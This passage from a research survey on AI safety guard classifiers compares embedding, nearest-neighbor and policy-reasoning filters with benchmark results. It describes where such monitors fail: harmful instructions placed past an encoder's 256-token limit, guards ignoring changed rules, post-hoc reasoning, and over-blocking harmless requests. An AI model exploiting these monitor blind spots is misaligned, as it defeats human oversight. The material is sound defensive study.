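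A second type of embedding classifier compares the request with the average of each class. In the example, the harmful average is (0.3, 0.9) and the harmless average is (0.98, 0.14). The new request is at a cosine distance of 0.18 from the harmful average and 0.12 from the harmless one, so this classifier would allow it. The database posting is too far from the new request to be one of its three nearest neighbors, but it still moves the harmful average away from the request.

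A third type learns a boundary from the labeled embeddings. Logistic regression, the simplest common version, computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the request's embedding. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce errors on the labeled cases. Comparing a request with two averages also draws a straight boundary, but the averages alone determine where it runs, even if another line would make fewer mistakes.

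Only the nearest-neighbor classifier is exemplar matching in the full sense, because it needs the individual examples to classify a request. An average of the examples in a class is a prototype. A trained linear boundary keeps neither the examples nor a summary of them, so the operator could delete all the examples after training without changing any classifications. An operator can correct a nearest-neighbor filter by adding or removing one example and checking which classifications change, but has to refit a trained boundary.

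Class averages can work well if the distance takes account of how the features vary. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, apply them to hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally, layer by layer, as it reads a text. They use the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is a class average, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance, so features that vary a lot in ordinary text count for less. The system then combines the scores from several layers, using weights learned from labeled data.

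This method reached an average F1 of 90.2% on eight test sets with the hidden states of OLMo 2, an open language model, and 86.0% to 88.3% with those of three other base models. WildGuard, the classifier released with the WildGuardTest benchmark, reached 88.9%, and Llama Guard 3 reached 79.6%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their system on WildGuard's training data, so the comparison suggests that this method gets about as much from those labels as fine-tuning a whole language model does.

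Using only one average is much riskier. A filter could score each text by its similarity to the average safe text and flag whatever scores low. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, shows why this can go wrong. If μₛ and μᵤ are the averages of safe and unsafe embeddings, safe texts outscore unsafe ones on average by

(|μₛ|² − μᵤ · μₛ) / |μₛ|

which can be negative. For instance, if both averages point in the same direction but the safe one has length 0.5 and the unsafe one 0.6, the result is (0.25 − 0.30)/0.5 = −0.1. The unsafe texts would then look more like the safe average than the safe texts do.

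Kadadekar tested embedding similarity on answers to prompts rather than on requests. In two datasets with human labels, the safe and unsafe answers responded to the same prompts, so topic could not separate them. Across four encoders, similarity to the average embedding of the safe answers had an AUROC of 0.457 to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the same embeddings, the difference between the safe and unsafe averages gave 0.588 to 0.738, and a trained linear boundary gave 0.632 to 0.843. The embeddings contained information about safety, but a filter needed examples of both classes to use it. Similarity to one average is a crude way to use harmless examples alone, and better methods exist.

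### Exemplar models as kernel methods

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are, such as exp(−d) in the generalized context model, where d is the distance between them. Kernel classifiers classify a new case using a weighted sum of its similarities to stored cases. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Generalization and Similarity in Exemplar Models of Categorization*, showed that the generalized context model and ALCOVE are closely related to kernel logistic regression, which is one such classifier.

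The relationship is easiest to see in formulas. Let H be the summed similarity of a request to the harmful exemplars, let S be the same sum for the harmless ones, and let logistic(z) stand for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the function that logistic regression uses. Then:

Generalized context model: P(harmful) = H / (H + S) = logistic(log H − log S)

Kernel logistic regression: P(harmful) = logistic(Σ vᵢ k(x, xᵢ))

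In the second formula, k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity of the request x to the stored case xᵢ, and vᵢ is a weight that training assigns to that case. If every harmful case has weight 1 and every harmless case has weight −1, the sum is H − S.

The two models can disagree about a request unlike any stored example. Suppose H is 0.001 and S is 0.0001. The generalized context model uses the ratio of H to S and gives a 91% probability that the request is harmful. The kernel version uses the difference, which is almost zero, and gives 50%. An operator who wants unfamiliar requests to go to a human reviewer would probably prefer the 50% result.

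Learned weights for individual cases also make a classifier more flexible, sometimes too flexible. Suppose it has stored an approved transfer and an unapproved one whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. To output +1 (harmful) for the unapproved transfer and −1 (harmless) for the approved one, the kernel sum needs weights of 50 and −50, since 50 − 0.98 × 50 = 1. With weights that large, a trivial change of wording can reverse the verdict. Kernel methods usually prevent this with regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. Jäkel and colleagues argue that exemplar models can generalize well with the same technique. Regularization protects against noise, but it also makes the classifier worse at separating cases whose embeddings barely differ, such as these two transfers.

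The psychological models and embedding filters differ most in where the feature weights come from. A person, or ALCOVE, can learn during the task that permission matters more than topic. In a typical embedding filter, somebody else trained the encoder on general text before the operator labeled any requests. That training largely determined how far apart two texts lie, and cosine distance gives every number in the embedding the same weight. A nearest-neighbor filter can add examples but can't increase the weight of permission. A classifier that learns a boundary can reweight the numbers it receives, provided they contain the relevant information.

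An operator can also retrain the encoder. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, did so with groups of three texts, an anchor A, a text P with the same label and a text N with a different one. Training reduced the penalty

max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1)

which reaches zero once N is at least one unit farther from the anchor than P is. This pulls texts with the same label together and pushes the others away. With a classifier trained on the new embeddings, their system of 67 million parameters reached an F1 of 0.89 on a safety dataset from Nvidia, equal to the published score of WildGuard, which has 7 billion. They had removed the ambiguous prompts from their test data, which makes the comparison somewhat generous.

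They avoided encoders trained to recognize contradictions, because two statements that contradict each other usually share a topic and their method treats safety much like topic classification. Such a system may therefore miss the difference between "the data owner has approved this transfer" and "the data owner has refused this transfer", which a filter for agents needs to detect.

### How good can nearest neighbors get?

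In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart bounded the error rate of a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest stored example. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the same embeddings. With two classes and an unlimited supply of stored examples, the nearest-neighbor error rate lies between R and 2R(1 − R).

For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, the nearest-neighbor rule is wrong on at most 9.5%. Cover and Hart proved the upper limit under some conditions on how the cases are distributed, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved it without those conditions.

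R is above zero when harmful and harmless requests have the same embedding. Suppose 20% of the requests at some point in the embedding space are harmful because they lack an approval that the embedding doesn't record. The best classifier labels them all harmless and is wrong 20% of the time. With unlimited examples, a new request's nearest neighbor sits at practically the same point, and its label is harmful with probability 0.2, whether or not the new request is harmful. A nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32% of the time.

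A majority vote among 13 such neighbors would lower the error rate to about 20.4%, but adding more neighbors or examples cannot lower it below 20%. Doing that requires a better representation, such as one that includes the approval record.

The bound supports the voting method but doesn't measure how good a given embedding is. It also assumes that the stored examples and new requests come from the same source, but attackers choose their requests to get past the filter. Most filters also store far fewer examples than the theorem requires.

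### kNNGuard: 100 examples and nine layers

In *kNNGuard*, Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) built a nearest-neighbor filter that needs no training. It compares new prompts with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden stored prompts, using both the hidden states of an ordinary language model and sentence embeddings.

For the first comparison, the system puts an instruction in front of each prompt that describes the domain and asks the language model to classify the text. It reads the hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word) in nine evenly spaced layers. Within each layer, it rescales every number by the average and spread of that number across the bank, then scales the whole list to length 1. It finds the 13 stored prompts with the smallest cosine distance dᵢ and computes

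s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a forbidden prompt and 0 for an allowed one.

The system then takes a weighted average of the nine layer scores. For each layer, it calculates a ratio J, the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers. These weights are similar to attention weights but apply to whole layers, so if a layer mixes topic and permission, the system has to accept or discount both together.

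The second comparison uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder, with the same vote among 13 neighbors. To combine the hidden-state and embedding scores, the system treats each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, it uses only the more confident score. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. For example, a hidden-state score of 0.90 and an embedding score of 0.30 have confidences of 0.40 and 0.20, so the result is 0.90. Scores of 0.70 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15, so the result is their weighted average, 0.55. This method works only if scores farther from 0.5 are more likely to be right.

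kNNGuard can include an instruction that asks the language model to classify the prompt, so it doesn't have to rely only on stored examples. The model has already processed this instruction by the last token, and the nearest stored examples help to interpret the resulting hidden state. Hidden states produced with the instruction separated the two classes more clearly than sentence embeddings did.

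Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), the security company's summary of its research with Lancaster University, gives results for six domains. In the three topical domains (instructions for code, code outputs and medical prompts), the filter had to recognize what belonged in the application. Its F1 scores there were 99.1%, 99.3% and 95.3%, with false-block rates of at most 0.9%. The other three domains were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The average F1 score over all six was 87.4%, which implies an average of about 77% on the last three.

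| Filter | Average F1 | False-block rate plus share missed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

Nvidia fine-tuned both of the classifiers compared with kNNGuard. Mindgard tested each one only on the domains relevant to it and warns that the results are not fully comparable. This matters most for the comparison with Safety Guard, because kNNGuard's average includes the three topical domains where kNNGuard did best. On the harder domains, kNNGuard scored 77%, which may be no better than Safety Guard's 79.2%. The results support the claim that 100 examples can define a topic very well, but they are much weaker evidence that 100 examples are enough to recognize harm.

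The clearer advantage of comparing requests with stored examples is speed. Building the 100-example bank took about 8 seconds. Processing a full bank of 13,854 prompts took about 7 minutes, compared with about 7 hours for fine-tuning the same language model. An operator who discovers a new kind of misuse could add examples of it to the filter within minutes.

### What happens to long inputs

An agent's filter may have to process a long document or a history of many steps. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard on such inputs with two language models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The harmful-content prompts came from Aegis 2.0, a newer version of Nvidia's safety dataset.

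The hidden-state comparison had an average AUROC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.554, little better than guessing, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. The stored examples were all short, and hidden states shift as a text gets longer, so long harmless prompts did not lie near the short harmless examples. A single hidden state at the end also has to represent thousands of tokens, so one dangerous passage can have little effect on it.

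Two changes reversed most of the drop in performance on long prompts. Ronchetti first added another bank of 50 long examples per class and compared each prompt with the bank that matched its length. This raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722. Ronchetti then read the hidden state at every 256th token, scored each position separately and averaged the two highest scores. With both changes, the AUROC was 0.828, higher than the original system's score on short prompts.

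Sentence embeddings had much less trouble, averaging 0.785 on the long prompts even with the short examples, although the encoder discards everything after the first 256 tokens. The opening was enough because the harmful topic was present throughout these texts. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last pieces separately, each had an AUROC above 0.8. With length-matched examples, sentence embeddings were both the simplest method and the best, reaching 0.894 compared with 0.886 for the combined system.

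An encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens can't detect a harmful instruction on page nine of an otherwise ordinary document.

In the audit's second task, each input contained a passage, a question and an answer, and the filter had to flag answers that the passage didn't support. Sentence embeddings scored between about 0.46 and 0.56 AUROC at every input length, including short inputs that fit within the encoder's limit. Replacing the encoder with one that reads up to 32,768 tokens didn't help. Supported and unsupported answers usually have the same topic, and an embedding of the whole text carries little information about whether its parts agree.

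The hidden states did far better on short inputs, scoring above 0.99. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, they reached 0.853 once the bank included longer examples, but on inputs over 1,000 tokens they never exceeded 0.607. Reading the hidden states at intervals made the decline worse, because the answer came at the end and there was nothing to check at earlier positions. The short and long examples also came from different source datasets, so length may not explain the whole decline.

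This second task is more like judging an agent's actions than the first one is. Whether an agent may send a file depends on whether the recipient in the tool call matches the permission given earlier, just as the correctness of an answer depends on the passage. The analogy suggests that sentence embeddings will often miss violations of permission even when the input contains all the necessary text. The results on this task also show a weakness in how kNNGuard combines scores. On the longest inputs, with length-matched examples, adding the uninformative embedding score lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.515.

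### Do embeddings capture intent?

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers on the same sentence embeddings. The system decodes any hidden text it recognizes, encodes the prompt as 384 numbers, and blocks the prompt if the calculated probability of harm is at least 0.25. The training data consisted of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
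|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbors | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, so their decision boundary can bend. With thousands of labeled examples, both trained classifiers outperformed the nearest-neighbor classifier. The nearest-neighbor classifier had the highest precision, so part of the gap in recall comes from using the same threshold for every classifier. But its lower AUROC means it also ranked the prompts less accurately. The fastest version took about 38 milliseconds per prompt, almost all of it for encoding, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2.

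Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that the embeddings "capture intent rather than relying only on surface-level keywords". Their evidence is that the filter allowed most of the harmless prompts, although these included sensitive questions about medicine, law and historical violence. With logistic regression, the filter wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless prompts.

The data can't support this conclusion, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. The harmless prompts all came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, while the harmful training prompts came from people trying to provoke an AI system into bad behavior. A classifier could do well by learning what AlpacaEval prompts look like and blocking everything else. The harmful test prompts came from new collections, which makes the test harder, but 800 of the 2,568 were in Bengali, so a classifier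 could identify those by language alone.

A fair test of the claim would use matched pairs from a single source and include a classifier given only the topic, to show how much of the score topic alone can explain. Among the studies above, Kadadekar's experiment comes closest to this. With the prompt held constant, a trained linear boundary reached at most 0.843 on the human-labeled answers, far below the 0.984 of logistic regression in Reflex-Guard. The encoders and the task were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of topic and source, but it is a reason to expect a lower score when topic and source can't raise it.

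Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that embeddings can distinguish requested actions. Two people who type the same sentence with different intentions get the same embedding.

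## How policy classifiers reason from written rules

An operator has to supply labeled examples to train an embedding classifier to block unapproved transfers, and the classifier may learn the wrong difference between them. A policy classifier receives a written rule instead, and it often gives reasons for its verdict. But it can fail to apply the rule, or cite a rule that had no effect on its verdict.

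### From a policy to a verdict

Suppose a company's policy has two numbered rules. Rule 1 forbids sending customer records outside the company unless the data owner has approved the transfer, and rule 2 forbids deleting them. An agent proposes to email a file of complaints to a contractor, and nothing in the input shows an approval. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, break the judgment into three steps:

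1. The model states what the request is meant to achieve, looking past role-play, hypotheticals and indirect phrasing. Here, the aim is to give customer records to a contractor.
2. It picks out the rules that bear on this aim and checks each one. Rule 1 applies because the contractor is outside the company, and the approval is missing. The model skips rule 2, which is irrelevant.
3. It gives a verdict with the number of each violated rule: "unsafe, policy 1".

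The model identifies what the user wants before it determines which rule applies. An error at any step can make the verdict wrong. The model might treat the file as an ordinary summary, miss that a contractor counts as an outsider, or find a violation and still output "safe".

Nothing in a language model enforces the strict match that Hahn and Chater expect of a rule. The model produces each step by predicting text, so it could treat a note that the data owner "has seen" the file as an approval.

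A careful layout can make some of these errors less likely. Artificial Analysis published a complete example, a general safety policy in five parts:

- Instructions set the task and tell the model not to obey anything in the message it is judging.
- Definitions separate a request for help with harm, a message that is itself harmful, and a harmless mention of a sensitive topic.
- Criteria list nine kinds of violation, such as criminal activity and malware, and treat everything else as safe.
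- Six short messages with labels show how to apply the criteria, so even this rule-based design contains a few exemplars.
- A final part fixes the format of the answer.

In the customer-records policy, the definitions would have to establish what counts as "outside the company" and what counts as "approval".

A supplied policy can also permit something that a classifier would otherwise block. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) includes a question about using dietary supplements to lower cholesterol. This would be unsafe under the default policy. Under a custom policy that allows general health advice, the model's reasoning cites that permission and its verdict is "safe".

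### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download. Developers using them supply the policy each time the model runs, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Both gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open general-purpose reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the method to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In training, Safety Reasoner labeled content under a policy and received a reward when its judgment matched that of human experts. OpenAI did not directly train the wording of gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, because it wanted the text to remain useful for understanding how the models apply policies.

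OpenAI contrasts this design with traditional safety classifiers, which never see the policy. They infer what unsafe content has in common, and how it differs from safe content, from thousands of examples that people labeled under the policy. If the policy changes, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, whereas a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy text. OpenAI recommends reasoning from a written policy for harms that are new or changing, for subtle subjects, and when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.

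OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with their base models, Safety Reasoner, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
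| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

For multi-policy accuracy, the model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if it gives the right label under every one. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. The scores are therefore less alarming than they look, but they show that giving the right label under one policy is much easier than doing so under many at once.

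Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points over the base models, but it raised F1 on the public sets by only 3 to 4 points. Training a model to read policies seems to matter most when it has several to read. The smaller model is nearly as good as the larger one, so an operator on a limited budget loses little by using it.

OpenAI names two limitations of its gpt-oss-safeguard models. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform them, and OpenAI suggests training such a classifier for the more complex risks. The models are also slow and need a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power, even though small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology first select the content that needs it.

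gpt-oss-safeguard has no clear lead in independent tests on public data. In *Paved with True Intents*, the 120b model averaged an F1 of 0.807 over five test sets, barely above its base model's 0.803. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts, and a Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, had the highest recall at 84%. That ranking uses only recall, which doesn't count false alarms.

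Artificial Analysis also included both models in its 2026 comparison. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. No single guard was best across the 7,232 prompts. Some caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, and others did the opposite.

Artificial Analysis wrote the broad policy described above for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on all three test sets. The comparison therefore measures how well the models recognize a common notion of harm, but it can't show whether they would follow an unusual policy. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test, among other abilities, whether models can follow a policy supplied at run time.

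### A supplied policy and a learned taxonomy

Like gpt-oss-safeguard, GuardReasoner, which Yue Liu and colleagues released in 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But it learned its categories of harm from 127,465 training examples, each with a chain of reasoning and labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. An operator who wants to change what it blocks has to retrain it.

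Designers can choose separately whether to give a classifier a policy and whether to have it write out its reasoning, and they have tried every combination. DynaGuard, for instance, reads a supplied policy and gives its verdict directly, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 can work with or without reasoning.

| | Writes reasoning first | Gives the verdict directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a policy at run time | gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 with reasoning on | DynaGuard, Nemotron 3.5 with reasoning off |
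| Learned its categories in training | GuardReasoner | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard |

Li and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner a list of policy rules, which its training had not prepared it to use, and then changed the order of the list. Its accuracy was 61% with the original order and 67% with the others. The order of the rules doesn't affect whether a request violates one, so a guard that used the list properly should have scored the same each time. This result doesn't necessarily apply to gpt-oss-safeguard.

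### Does reasoning make verdicts more accurate?

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether reasoning improves a guard model. Reasoning guards usually also differ from older guards in size, base model and training data, so a higher score doesn't show that the reasoning helped. Na removed these differences by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples twice, once to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict.

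Na scored both on 13 public test sets and averaged the F1 for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Each figure below is the mean of three training runs, which varied by no more than 0.4.

| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

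Reasoning made no measurable difference on Llama and clearly hurt performance on T5, an older model. Na gives the T5 result less weight because T5 may be bad at producing long outputs without accumulating errors.

ModernBERT is an encoder and doesn't write text. Na's version, called LeanGuard, turns the whole conversation into one embedding and uses trained linear boundaries to derive the verdicts from it. It is therefore an embedding classifier with a retrained encoder. LeanGuard scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion parameters (82.50), with about a hundredth of the computation. Since ModernBERT also had newer pretraining, Na concludes only that such a classifier is good enough.

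The gap was much larger when Na set the thresholds so that each guard wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless cases. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and GuardReasoner 10.1%. GuardReasoner's scores cluster near 0 and 1 once it has written its reasoning, which makes it hard to separate the most certain violations from the rest. For an agent that handles thousands of harmless requests a day, the gap at this threshold could matter more than a point of F1.

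These results have limits. The test sets are standard moderation benchmarks with fixed categories, and no guard received a policy to apply. Na trained the models for one pass through the data, and the published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had a longer training process, scored 0.63 points above the verdict-only Llama. Na also acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps, combines rules or requires looking something up. Checking whether a data owner has approved a transfer could involve all three.

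*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) suggests that reasoning may help more with classifying requests than responses. It compared a reasoning guard for text and images with ResponseGuard, which scores a case by its similarity to two learned "safe" reference points and four "harmful" ones. ResponseGuard scored slightly higher on responses (77.3 against 76.6). The reasoning guard scored higher on requests (78.7 against 75.9), but most of that lead came from images, and on text requests alone it was ahead by 0.7 points.

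*Paved with True Intents* gives better evidence for an intermediate step. For 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier, annotators wrote one sentence describing what the user wanted. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to write this description before giving a label, reached an F1 of 0.750 on two validation sets. The same model reached 0.668 when trained on labels alone, and at most 0.687 when asked to reason first without this training.

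The study then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write its own reasoning, a description of the user's intent and a label. Rewarding only correct labels gave an average F1 of 0.818 on five test sets. Also rewarding the description for how well it matched the human one raised the average to 0.836, the highest of any model in the study. Both versions wrote out their reasoning, so this gain comes from interpreting the request correctly rather than from reasoning alone.

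The study's annotators described intent by naming the information or output the user was trying to get, without guessing at motives that the text didn't support. Intent in this sense is mostly a description of the requested action, which is close to what an agent filter most needs to recognize.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the intent study had about a hundredth as many prompts as Na did. With so few examples, labels alone give little information about why a prompt is harmful, and a sentence about the prompt's aim adds some of it. With Na's 127,465 examples, the labels may be enough. Neither study tested this explanation.

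The evidence that reasoning helps is also mixed for guards that read a supplied policy, where a larger benefit seems most likely. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning guards scored 3–4% higher than other guards on custom policies. Full-length reasoning worked better than a single sentence on these policies, but the single sentence was competitive on standard benchmarks. Guards trained with reasoning kept part of their advantage when reasoning was switched off, so some of the benefit comes from the training rather than from writing out the reasons.

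NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 with reasoning on and off in nine custom-policy settings. Reasoning helped in five, hurt in three and made no difference in one. It raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73. NVIDIA describes an earlier model, which could also run with or without reasoning, as very effective for standard safety categories with reasoning off. An operator with an unusual policy would have to test both modes on that policy.

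### Does the reasoning determine the verdict?

Even when reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, an operator might want it as a record of why the filter blocked something. That record is useful only if the stated reasons influenced the verdict.

Na concludes from two tests that the reasoning guard mostly reaches its verdict first and then generates reasoning to justify it. In the first test, Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same inputs, and the final verdict changed for only 5.08% of them. In the second, Na trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's hidden state at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to earlier hidden states. The classifier's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

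The stable verdicts alone don't prove this. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 twice may write down different steps each time and still get 408, even though the steps were necessary. The hidden states are better evidence, and so is the finding that a model trained without any reasoning does just as well.

The way developers produce training data makes such justification likely. GuardReasoner's example reasoning supports a label that was already fixed. In *LPG* and *ConsisGuard*, a larger model wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct verdict. A guard trained on these texts learns what a good defense of a verdict looks like, which is different from learning how to reach one.

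A guard's reasons and its verdict sometimes disagree. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this happens. In under-enforcement, the guard describes a harmful risk and then answers "safe". For example, it might note that the contractor has no approval and still allow the email. In over-enforcement, the guard explains why a request is acceptable and then blocks it. *Paved with True Intents* found a similar problem in six cases where a model wrongly blocked a harmless prompt. The model had described the user's aim in nearly the same words as a better-trained model that allowed the prompt.

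Wang and colleagues scored each case on whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. They kept only the training examples that scored well on both, then trained the guard to preserve the connection between the parts of the network involved in reasoning and those involved in the verdict. The resulting 7-billion-parameter guard reached an average F1 of 81.6 on requests, compared with 80.8 for the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and made fewer errors of both kinds.

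A guard that reasons more consistently can still be less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used a more common training method, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, the consistency score was higher (9.65 vs. 9.36) but F1 was lower (80.7 vs. 81.6). A guard can misread a request and then reason consistently from that mistake. Automated judges assigned the consistency scores, and Wang and colleagues call for broader checks by people.

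Other designers keep the intermediate steps without having the guard write them out. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) started with a guard that writes the best harmless interpretation of a request, then the best harmful one, and then a comparison of the two. They trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to do the same with 32 learned internal tokens in a single pass. LR-Guard had a higher F1 than the first guard in six of nine comparisons and took 0.5 seconds per request, compared with the first guard's 9.8.

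Islam and colleagues also tested whether the internal states affect the verdict by replacing the states for one request with those from another of similar length. When the other request had the opposite label, the model generally became less confident in the correct answer. The states therefore influence the verdict, but the test can't show what they contain. They might encode a comparison of two interpretations or just a leaning toward "safe" or "unsafe".

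LR-Guard can produce readable reasons on request, but it generates them only after the verdict, and they don't affect it. Because LR-Guard learned to reproduce the original guard's text, these reasons are roughly what that guard would have written. An auditor could easily mistake them for a record of how LR-Guard reached its verdict.

OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Many evaluations don't check for this. *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, measures whether its guard gives the right verdict and names the right rule, but not whether its explanations are factually correct.

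### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

To test whether a classifier follows a rule, researchers can change the rule, keep the request the same and see whether the verdict changes when it should. This test is more direct than reading the classifier's written reasoning, which doesn't prove that it followed the rule.

Li and colleagues took requests that violated a supplied policy and deleted only the violated rules, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% with reasoning turned on. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, switched in only 36% and kept blocking the other requests, although no remaining rule forbade them. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the order of the rules changed, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

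Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, use the term "rule blindness" for a guard's failure to change its verdict when the rule changes. In one example, a guard correctly flags a company for keeping personal data for 400 days when the limit is 90, but it still flags the case after the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or remove it.

They also built a test that no guard can pass by looking at the request alone. It crosses two rules with two scenarios, as in this invented version:

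| | Send the complaints to the legal team | Send the complaints to the support team |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: only the legal team may receive complaints | allowed | violation |
| Rule: only the support team may receive complaints | violation | allowed |

A guard that ignores the rule or reads only the rule gets half of these cases right. None of the fast guards that Sadhu and colleagues tried could reliably combine the rule with the case, but guards that reasoned step by step could. This is the best evidence for reasoning, and Na's experiment could not have found it because none of its guards were given a rule. The result resembles Smith and Sloman's finding that people judged by something other than similarity only when they put their reasons into words.

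A policy classifier can cite the correct rule without following it. Li and colleagues designed the guard LPG to cite the rules behind each verdict so that its decisions would depend on them. LPG reasons in internal states and writes only the verdict and rule numbers. Sadhu and colleagues found that it cited the correct rule 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when they replaced that rule with one that permitted the behavior. An auditor could not detect this problem from the citations alone.

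Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public compliance benchmarks and found that results on four of them don't show whether a classifier uses the written rules. A simple model that counts words and never sees the policy did well on those four, scoring 0.982 on DynaBench.

The same failure occurs with agent actions. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a request to keep public analytics data for 90 days under a policy that set 90 days as the maximum. After an edit lowered the limit to 30 days, the guard correctly changed its separate safety verdict to "unsafe" but still classified the request as compliant with the policy. To catch the violation, the guard only had to compare one number in the policy with one number in the request.

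Even with the complete policy, a classifier may misapply conditions that are exact. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested six models as separate checkers of an agent's actions against a policy of seven conditions. On average, they allowed 18% of unauthorized requests. Two allowed more than 40%, and another rejected 40% of legitimate requests. Many of the failures involved records that resembled the required authorization but didn't match it. The people who sorted Builders and Diggers made similar mistakes with the rule on paper in front of them.

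## The same request in different words

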